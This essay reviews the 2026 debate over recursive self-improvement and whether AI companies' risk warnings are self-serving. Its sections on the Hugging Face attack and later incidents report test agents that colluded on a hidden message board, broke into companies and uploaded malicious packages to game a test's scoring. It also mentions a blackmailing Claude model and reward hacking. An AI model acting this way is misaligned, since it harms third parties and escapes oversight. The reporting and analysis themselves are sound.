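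Programmers' own use of AI tools can confirm their doubts about AGI. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study in which AI made engineers less productive. They also note that, in the reports companies publish with new models, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but have low pass rates on complex debugging. A programmer who spends the week debugging therefore sees the models do work they often fail at.

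Forecasts of superhuman AI also go back decades. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and in 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machines within thirty years, a deadline that has passed. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next date, but they are weak evidence about whether the mechanism could work. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that an explosion is near, concedes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

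This account of programmers' scepticism is plausible but not based on measurement. Personal experience is also a limited guide to what happens inside AI companies. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. They may be exaggerating more than other workers or getting more out of the tools, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Observers who agree about what the tools do can still disagree about their significance. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that some see AI's current use in research as the beginning of a feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools in work that humans direct.

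### A small model of the feedback loop

Cegłowski opened his talk with the story of the Los Alamos physicists who had to ask whether an atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire. They could answer because they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate whether the fire would sustain itself. Researchers can ask a similar question about AI, but they know the relevant quantities much less precisely.

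Suppose that AI systems do all the research that improves AI software. Let r be the number of times the software's quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort anyone has put in so far. Suppose also that research effort per month is proportional to the software's quality.

Take r = 0.5, and say that researchers have already put in 10 units of effort. Doubling the quality requires two doublings of the total, from 10 units to 40, which is 30 units of new work. The next doubling takes the total from 40 to 160, which is 120 units. The AI has four times as much work to do and does it twice as fast, so the second doubling takes twice as long as the first. In general, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, at twice the speed, so:

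time for this doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Work, compared with the last doubling | Time, compared with the last doubling | If one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

Below r = 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the research. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first machine able to design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues dispute this, because full automation is not enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Above r = 1, each doubling is faster than the last. At r = 2, an endless series of doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is impossible in practice,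 so something would have to interrupt the process, and the model doesn't show how far the software would have improved by then.

People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the term. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (2026) found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others for a loop that needs no humans. By the loosest definition, it is happening now, and would be even if the feedback were too weak to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

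The model makes it easier to see what each doubter disputes. Someone who thinks ideas are getting harder to find is saying that r is low. Someone who thinks AI cannot do the difficult parts of research, or that research has to wait for chips and experiments, denies that effort rises in proportion to quality. Chollet's argument about the environment is a general version of this objection. People who stress practice in the physical world can accept every doubling in the table and still doubt that skill at AI research turns into skill at anything else.

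A person can also be dismissive of AI in general and still find recursive self-improvement plausible. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, posted on LessWrong, starts from a claim it treats as indisputable, that AI can write short programs. It argues that researchers will therefore almost certainly use AI to speed up AI research, and it calls recursive self-improvement "scarily plausible", though it also lists reasons for doubt.

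### What the measurements of 2026 show

To see whether the real loop is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the assumption that effort is proportional to quality with estimates. They multiplied three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computing power don't grow. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The return to research, r, was set at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been estimated to triple each year.

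They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep progress at a constant rate, or increase it by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

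The economists roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. In the small model, a loop this strong makes each doubling take about 1.3 times as long as the last. AI would speed up research, but progress would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

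Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the figure is only about 4% per point. They also think the gain per point is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, it was 19% per point, which is over the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, since one estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. The calculation is therefore a reason to think a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun, but it is weak evidence that one is implausible.

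Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.7 times on the economists' central figures. The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarises its arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam argues that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating. He also argues that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and that continued acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money. Smith also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

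The use of AI in research was growing quickly. An OpenAI chart discussed by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. An index that Anthropic published in September shows that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. But at that point the company had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, so Naam's last argument was still a fair reading of the evidence.

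The view that AGI and recursive self-improvement are implausible became harder to defend in November. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged it might now be progressing twice as fast as in 2024–2025. METR, which had examined the company's internal data, concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Smith cautions that the data are not public and that METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index.

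Estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the index used. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Anthropic's Mythos model looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, but outsiders estimated that it was on the existing trend on Epoch's index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. These skills are the most useful for AI research, so faster progress in them could strengthen the self-improvement loop before it showed in other work.

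A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the small model, extra effort speeds up progress at any value of r, but progress keeps accelerating only if r is high enough. Some people who expect rapid progress also urged caution. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi welcomed the general shift towards shorter timelines but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

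### Experiments, chips and practice

The doubters' strongest remaining arguments are about what AI research needs besides intelligence. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a company that added a thousand automated researchers might mostly lengthen the wait for the same machines. This would matter less if better ideas could replace experiments, but the study Cunningham and colleagues cite on that question was inconclusive.

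The supply of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. The economists illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising efficiency to 1,000 doesn't increase it unless training compute also grows. Real AI development is less rigid, but the example shows how a large improvement in algorithms could have little immediate effect.

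Improvement can also stall if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that require 50 units of resources each. If AI makes one stage 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and perfecting that stage would save only another half unit. Progress would be dramatic at first, then stop until AI learned to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster.

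Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment in which an automated system made about 700 attempts overnight to speed up the training of a small language model. Twenty of its changes were kept, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The approach worked because a machine can keep trying after hundreds of failures and because the measure of success was clear. Bhavsar warns that such systems exploit flaws in a measure to improve their scores.

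AI was doing less well at research problems that had already held people up. In May 2026, OpenAI's best model could solve 8% of a set of bottlenecks the company's researchers had met, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Several newer models have come out since. There is also some evidence against the idea that AI lacks the judgment to direct research. When Anthropic compared AI's decisions about what to do next with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

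*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practising them, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example does not help where no examples exist. Simulation does not help either, because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. On this view, AI could become superhuman at writing AI software and remain mediocre at, say, running a factory until companies had deployed it in many factories.

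Smith quotes a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is much like mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. Patel also believes AI research has many easy gains that a persistent enough system could find. His reply is effective against people who think AI cannot do the research, but less effective against the argument about practice, because a mathematician can check a proof at a desk and most work cannot be checked that way.

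In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that they do not consider the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nobody has refuted the bottleneck arguments, and some of the mechanisms are real. It is not known whether they would limit an acceleration to a few months or a few decades.

### The charge that nobody can test the argument

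Barnett and colleagues object to the way safety advocates argue. Their essay criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will develop preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say that the book offers parables instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no specific, falsifiable predictions about today's systems.

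Barnett and colleagues focus mainly on six examples from the book's online appendix, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think that such behaviour looks like the product of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are entirely human, and also rare in chatbots. They also object that the theory doesn't count friendly behaviour as evidence against it, since an AI might only be playing a friendly role. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is logically possible but implausible without specific evidence.

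Barnett and colleagues also have a technical answer to the comparison with evolution and contraception. Natural selection can change only an animal's genome, which contains none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all the network's parameters directly. They therefore think training is more like a human upbringing than like evolution, and a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. They also reject the idea that developers get only one try at a safe superintelligence. They expect AIs to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, similar to that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that time, people can find and correct problems.

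When someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that some dangers should not appear until systems are very capable. A model too weak to deceive its developers will not be caught deceiving them, so its good record is weak evidence about a stronger model. The same commenter complained that when researchers produce bad behaviour in a laboratory, critics call the set-up artificial. Another pointed out that an AI could be dangerous without having alien preferences, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough.

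The book's strongest claim, that a future AI will kill everyone, can fairly be called untestable. If both friendly and unfriendly behaviour fit that prediction, nothing observed beforehand can count for or against it. The charge of untestability is much weaker against other parts of the safety argument. Researchers could in principle measure the strength of the feedback loop, and also the tendency of capable agents to evade restrictions that get in the way of their task, as instrumental convergence predicts.

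Barnett and colleagues call the book's method closer to theology than to science, but they also warn that dismissing its authors as religious leaders would be unfair. This distinction is easy to lose on a forum, where people can reply "it's a religion" without giving their reasons, which would take an essay to explain.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. *Is This the Singularity?* describes the attack as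 an effort to get better test scores. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

In the BBC thread, boh argued that AI is just software that does nothing without human intent. That claim is now hard to defend in any form that would reassure people. OpenAI intended its agents to hack something and was testing the skills they used, but it did not intend them to attack another company or organise themselves on a hidden message board.

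The attack is also the kind of event that safety researchers had predicted. The agents had a narrow task and sought information and access that would help them complete it, regardless of the limits people had set. This explains the attack without supposing that they hated anyone or had any plan beyond the test, and the incident is not evidence that a more capable AI would kill everyone. The attack is also consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who accept that reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, is a plausible and concerning risk.

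Barnett and colleagues' confidence in gradual correction is harder to reconcile with the attack. People can correct a problem only after they notice it, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until a week after it had ended. OpenAI did then contain the agents, though, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so a defender of Barnett and colleagues could say that this is what an intermediate stage looks like. Their claim that harmful behaviour is rare also needs to be stated more carefully. *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That may still be a tiny fraction of all uses, but rare failures can matter a great deal when companies run so many agents.

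Cegłowski's line about the webcam supports the people he was mocking. He meant that engineers who cannot secure a camera have no hope of building a flawless moral code into a superintelligence, but the same lack of skill makes it harder to keep a capable AI that falls short of superintelligence inside a test environment. A programmer who thinks all software is broken therefore has equally good reasons to doubt grand forecasts and to worry about containment.

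### What would settle the remaining questions

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without giving away much. The most useful data would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how each divides its research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would replace much of the guesswork about whether the gain per point of capability is closer to 4% or 19%.

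To find out whether experiments are the bottleneck, a company could randomly vary how much research labour and computing power its teams get and compare their progress. Since that is expensive, the economists also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The argument about practice needs a different test. It is right if automated research makes models much better at AI engineering for a year or two but barely better at work for which there is little data, and wrong if the improvements spread to such work without large-scale deployment.

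The charge that safety advocates' claims are untestable would be much weaker if both advocates and doubters said in advance what they expect from the next generation of models. One commenter under the reposted essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. Bets can settle disagreements about capabilities, but nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so the most useful bets would be about warning signs, such as further escapes from test environments.

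Most of the figures that could persuade a doubter currently come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone who already distrusts those companies has a reason to discount the figures.

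## The view that warnings serve the companies that give them

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI while warning that it could be catastrophic. Many people on technical forums think this commercial interest is enough to explain the warnings. In the BBC thread, some commenters thought the companies were advertising, and others thought they wanted rules that would shut out competitors. Critics of the industry add that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing.

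People often treat these accusations as one, but each could be wrong while the others are right. Warnings work as advertising only if they impress customers or investors. They lead to regulatory capture only if legislators pass rules that hurt rivals more than the companies asking for them. They distract from other problems only if people who worry about extinction then worry less about, say, biased software or water use.

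### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but thinks that warnings help to sell AI, whether or not the people who give them intend this. He argues that AI is so expensive, and its business model so speculative, that companies need people to adopt it in every part of their lives. In his view, saying that AI could end civilisation makes it sound easily capable of everyday tasks such as handling someone's email.

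Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He argues that sincere fear can still help the companies' business, because it gives conscientious people a reason to build the technology before worse people do.

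Seymour also thinks the warnings are wrong. He argues that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, and that people who fear AI go from describing a regularity in its output to treating the regularity as a real cause that can generate further goals. This objection is weaker than it looks, because software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes this point, though it is just as sceptical about machines acting of their own volition.

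Serazio's own research offers some evidence against the marketing theory. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. Companies therefore seem to sell convenience when they pay for advertising. But commercials are aimed at consumers, and danger might appeal more to investors.

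Elon Musk was the only current leader of one of the largest technology companies who had stated explicitly that AI is an existential risk, according to a collection of leaders' statements that the journalist Garrison Lovely published in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024. If fear sold AI, the other leaders would also have had a good reason to spread it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the processors for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

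Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares allows a more direct test of this view, because it is written for investors. The company tells them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The section on risks has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). But companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and Mills also counts 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose technology isn't widely seen as an existential threat. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a great many risks.

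Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger considerably. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore sounded calmer when asking for money than when addressing the public, the opposite of what one would expect if warnings served the company. Lawyers may account for some of the filing's calm tone, however, and investors also see the public warnings in the news.

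Anthropic's warnings didn't drive investors away. They ordered many times more shares than were on sale, and the price rose 17% on the first day before falling 8.5% on the second, according to Reuters' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). But investors had been just as eager for SpaceX, which devoted 38 pages to risks, compared with Anthropic's 93. Demand for anything connected with AI is a simpler explanation for their interest than the appeal of the warnings.

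Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies also discourage current employees from talking about existential risk. He says the pressure is mostly cultural, but that staff sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are publicity. But Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he gave his estimate, and a company that cares about its message might want to choose who delivers it.

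The timing of the warnings doesn't settle whether they are self-serving either. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct, and an essay he published in 2024 didn't mention extinction. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation changed what such executives emphasised. When he reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that Altman had used the risk to win support for OpenAI and dropped it when it stopped being profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened, but guessed that Altman had been sincere in 2015.

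By the autumn of 2026 companies were warning loudly again, and The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggested that a slowdown might give certain companies time to raise their profits before selling shares. Each of these explanations is plausible, but if companies gain by warning, then by going quiet, and then by warning again, nothing they say could count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues found the same fault in how the safety side treats friendly AI behaviour.

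### "Too dangerous to release"

Programmers had seen a company warn about its own model before. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It said it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

Many machine-learning researchers found this funny. A user of r/MachineLearning asked whether to release a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners practise on, or keep it secret for fear of malicious use. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that every new human could spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The jokes reflected a serious complaint. Other researchers couldn't check a claim about a model they couldn't use, and the press repeated it anyway.

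OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two computer-science graduates had already built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The fear looks exaggerated for that model. The wider worry about easily produced machine-written text looks more justified now, and people who complain about "AI slop" would probably agree. A nine-month delay was also a modest precaution. But the episode gave programmers an example of a company calling a model dangerous and then releasing it without visible disaster.

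At least one person at OpenAI seems to have believed its warnings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes Amodei, who worked there before founding Anthropic, as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the announcement at the start of an article about how AI executives like to describe their products as dangerous. The institute's editors think this story helps hold off regulation. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) cites Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who remarks that car companies don't launch pickup trucks this way and recalls that AI companies have presented their products as dangerous before.

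Anthropic gave only selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, access to its Mythos model. The Straits Times' *AI's Doomsday Hype Highlights the Dark Art of Marketing* still calls the company's evidence unsettling. Mythos had found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security holes unknown to a program's makers, in several operating systems. Lusthaus (2026), who writes about cybercrime, says that finance ministers and central bankers expressed serious concern, while sceptical experts called the news a "nothingburger".

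This claim was much more specific than the one about GPT-2, and a software company that receives a report of a security hole can check whether it exists. But as in 2019, most outsiders couldn't test the model, because the restriction meant to prevent misuse also kept them from using it. Todd found that some estimates placed Mythos on the existing trend, not above it. That is a good reply to anyone who called the model a sudden leap, but a model on trend can still be dangerous if the trend has reached a dangerous level.

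Events the following summer made the general claim about hacking harder to dismiss. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one case, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had hit RubyGems, a widely used code repository. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

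Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's answer to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had connected its models to tools and relaxed their restrictions, so he thinks the programs did what people had set them up to do, and the story of a machine escaping control only made them look more powerful. This is a reasonable objection to talk of rebellion, but it doesn't explain the models' ability to hack. The incidents show that AI agents could break into real companies within months of Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview, which many people had taken for publicity, though none of them proves what Anthropic said about that model.

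### Rules that shut out competitors

Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. He expects such rules to permit surveillance and environmental damage while hindering smaller or foreign competitors. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller thinks it is more dangerous in the short run to let the people building AI decide how they are governed (Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*).

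The accusation rests on ordinary economics, since an established company could gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals proportionally more. Suppose a law requires tests and audits that cost every developer $10 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue Zvi puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, would take in the same amount in about 80 minutes.

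Critics could also point to Altman's suggestion to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government license the most capable models, since licensing is a classic barrier to entry. Even on LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo commented under *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought very much about how regulatory capture might make the risk worse.

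Most AI companies did not welcome safety rules when legislators proposed them, which counts against the claim that they issue warnings in order to get rules. California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. The Obsolete Newsletter calls it the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The bill was also poorly suited to driving out small competitors, since the cost threshold would have exempted nearly every start-up.

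OpenAI therefore asked for regulation in general but opposed the regulation on offer. This was the usual self-interest of a company that doesn't want to be regulated, and "regulatory capture" describes it poorly. Of the companies that warn most, Anthropic fits the accusation best. It asked for changes to the bill, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed Senate Bill 53, a milder successor that became law.

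The accusation became easier to make in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *AI #191*, Zvi describes the draft as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill. He thought Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse. He thought Amodei's later response was better, but he still found the situation troubling. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reports that Anthropic is the largest listed contributor to the campaign of Jay Obernolte, who introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act.

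The draft supports Stoller's complaint that the industry is writing its own rules. Its support for the charge of shutting out competitors is less clear, because a weaker bill would normally be easier for rivals to comply with too. A company could still prefer a weak law if it replaced a strong one. Showing capture in the strict sense would require finding provisions that Anthropic can meet easily and its competitors cannot.

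Anthropic's position on slowing down is just as ambiguous. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A company would say this if it wanted to preserve its lead, since a general slowdown leaves everyone where they are, but also if it sincerely feared a race, since slowing down alone would let a less careful company take the lead.

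Some of the people who make this accusation also have money at stake. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders who oppose regulation are among those promoting the accusation. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile account, accuses safety advocates of wanting to be permanent gatekeepers but concedes that most of them are sincere.

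### Attention taken from present harms

The linguist Emily Bender has made the distraction accusation for years, including in *The AI Con*, her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna. *"AI safety" is AI hype* (Bender, 2024) goes paragraph by paragraph through a TIME article about a report the US government commissioned. The report proposed making it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, and suggested that publishing the weights of powerful models might deserve jail time.

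Bender noticed that the proposed limit could be set just above the level of existing models such as GPT-4, so that the danger always lay slightly beyond what companies had already built. She also listed harms for which the report proposed no punishment, including the theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up a system's output, and pollution. She wrote that it would be business as usual for those. This is a stronger argument than the general complaint that extinction gets too much attention, because it identifies a policy that would leave companies' current products alone.

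Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. The Contrarian suggests this might work because the more people talk about what an AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do with it now.

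Warnings about AI's dangers might also cause harm now by making the technology seem more capable than it is. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to accept its wrong answers.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction theory in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about various dangers.

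Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, they were considerably more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that people can only worry a fixed amount, so that fear of extinction reduces their concern about other harms.

The experiments are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited. A legislature that spends its session on rogue superintelligence may not get round to biased hiring software, even if every voter cares about both. Seeing a few headlines in a survey is also different from seeing years of coverage. And the experiments couldn't measure which experts reporters choose to call. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that journalists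 treated Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, as an authority because he had worked on the technology. He also cites Bender's objection that the press ignores critical voices or labels them as scepticism.

The events of autumn 2026 don't look much like distraction, however. The Contrarian, though frustrated by the alarm, concedes that the alarm had more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, and that states and cities had begun to act. At Jacobin, at least, the alarm left plenty of room for criticism of the companies. The magazine published its article on present harms two weeks after Coxon's resignation. It had also run *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Lovely treats the existential risks as real and argues that managing them means taking on the power of the AI industry.

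### Alexander's rebuttal

On 15 October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander called all these accusations "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

Alexander cites both famous experts outside the companies and a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. The famous experts include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who turned to activism in 2023 and had never worked for a major AI company. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions too. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

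This refutes the claim that only people with something to sell are worried. Alexander also says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or were never there. His examples can't establish that, because he picked well-known people who had raised the alarm. To test it, someone would have to ask comparable groups inside and outside the companies the same questions. Even that survey might be misleading if Zvi is right that companies discourage their staff from speaking.

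The best evidence of early warnings concerns Amodei. On 27 October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, he discussed at length with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. By Hedley's account, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

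Amodei was therefore arguing for coordination, and losing those arguments, in 2017, years before he had a company that could gain from it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that he invented the idea in 2026 to protect Anthropic's share price. O'Connell (2026), a sceptic, also supports Alexander's point in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*. Over a decade ago, when AI barely had a presence in most people's lives, he spent months with people who feared it and heard much the same warnings.

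The case is weaker for Altman. His warning of February 2015 came less than a year before the founding of OpenAI, and he and the other founders gave fear of an uncontrolled AI as part of their reason for creating the organization. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and he may well have believed both.

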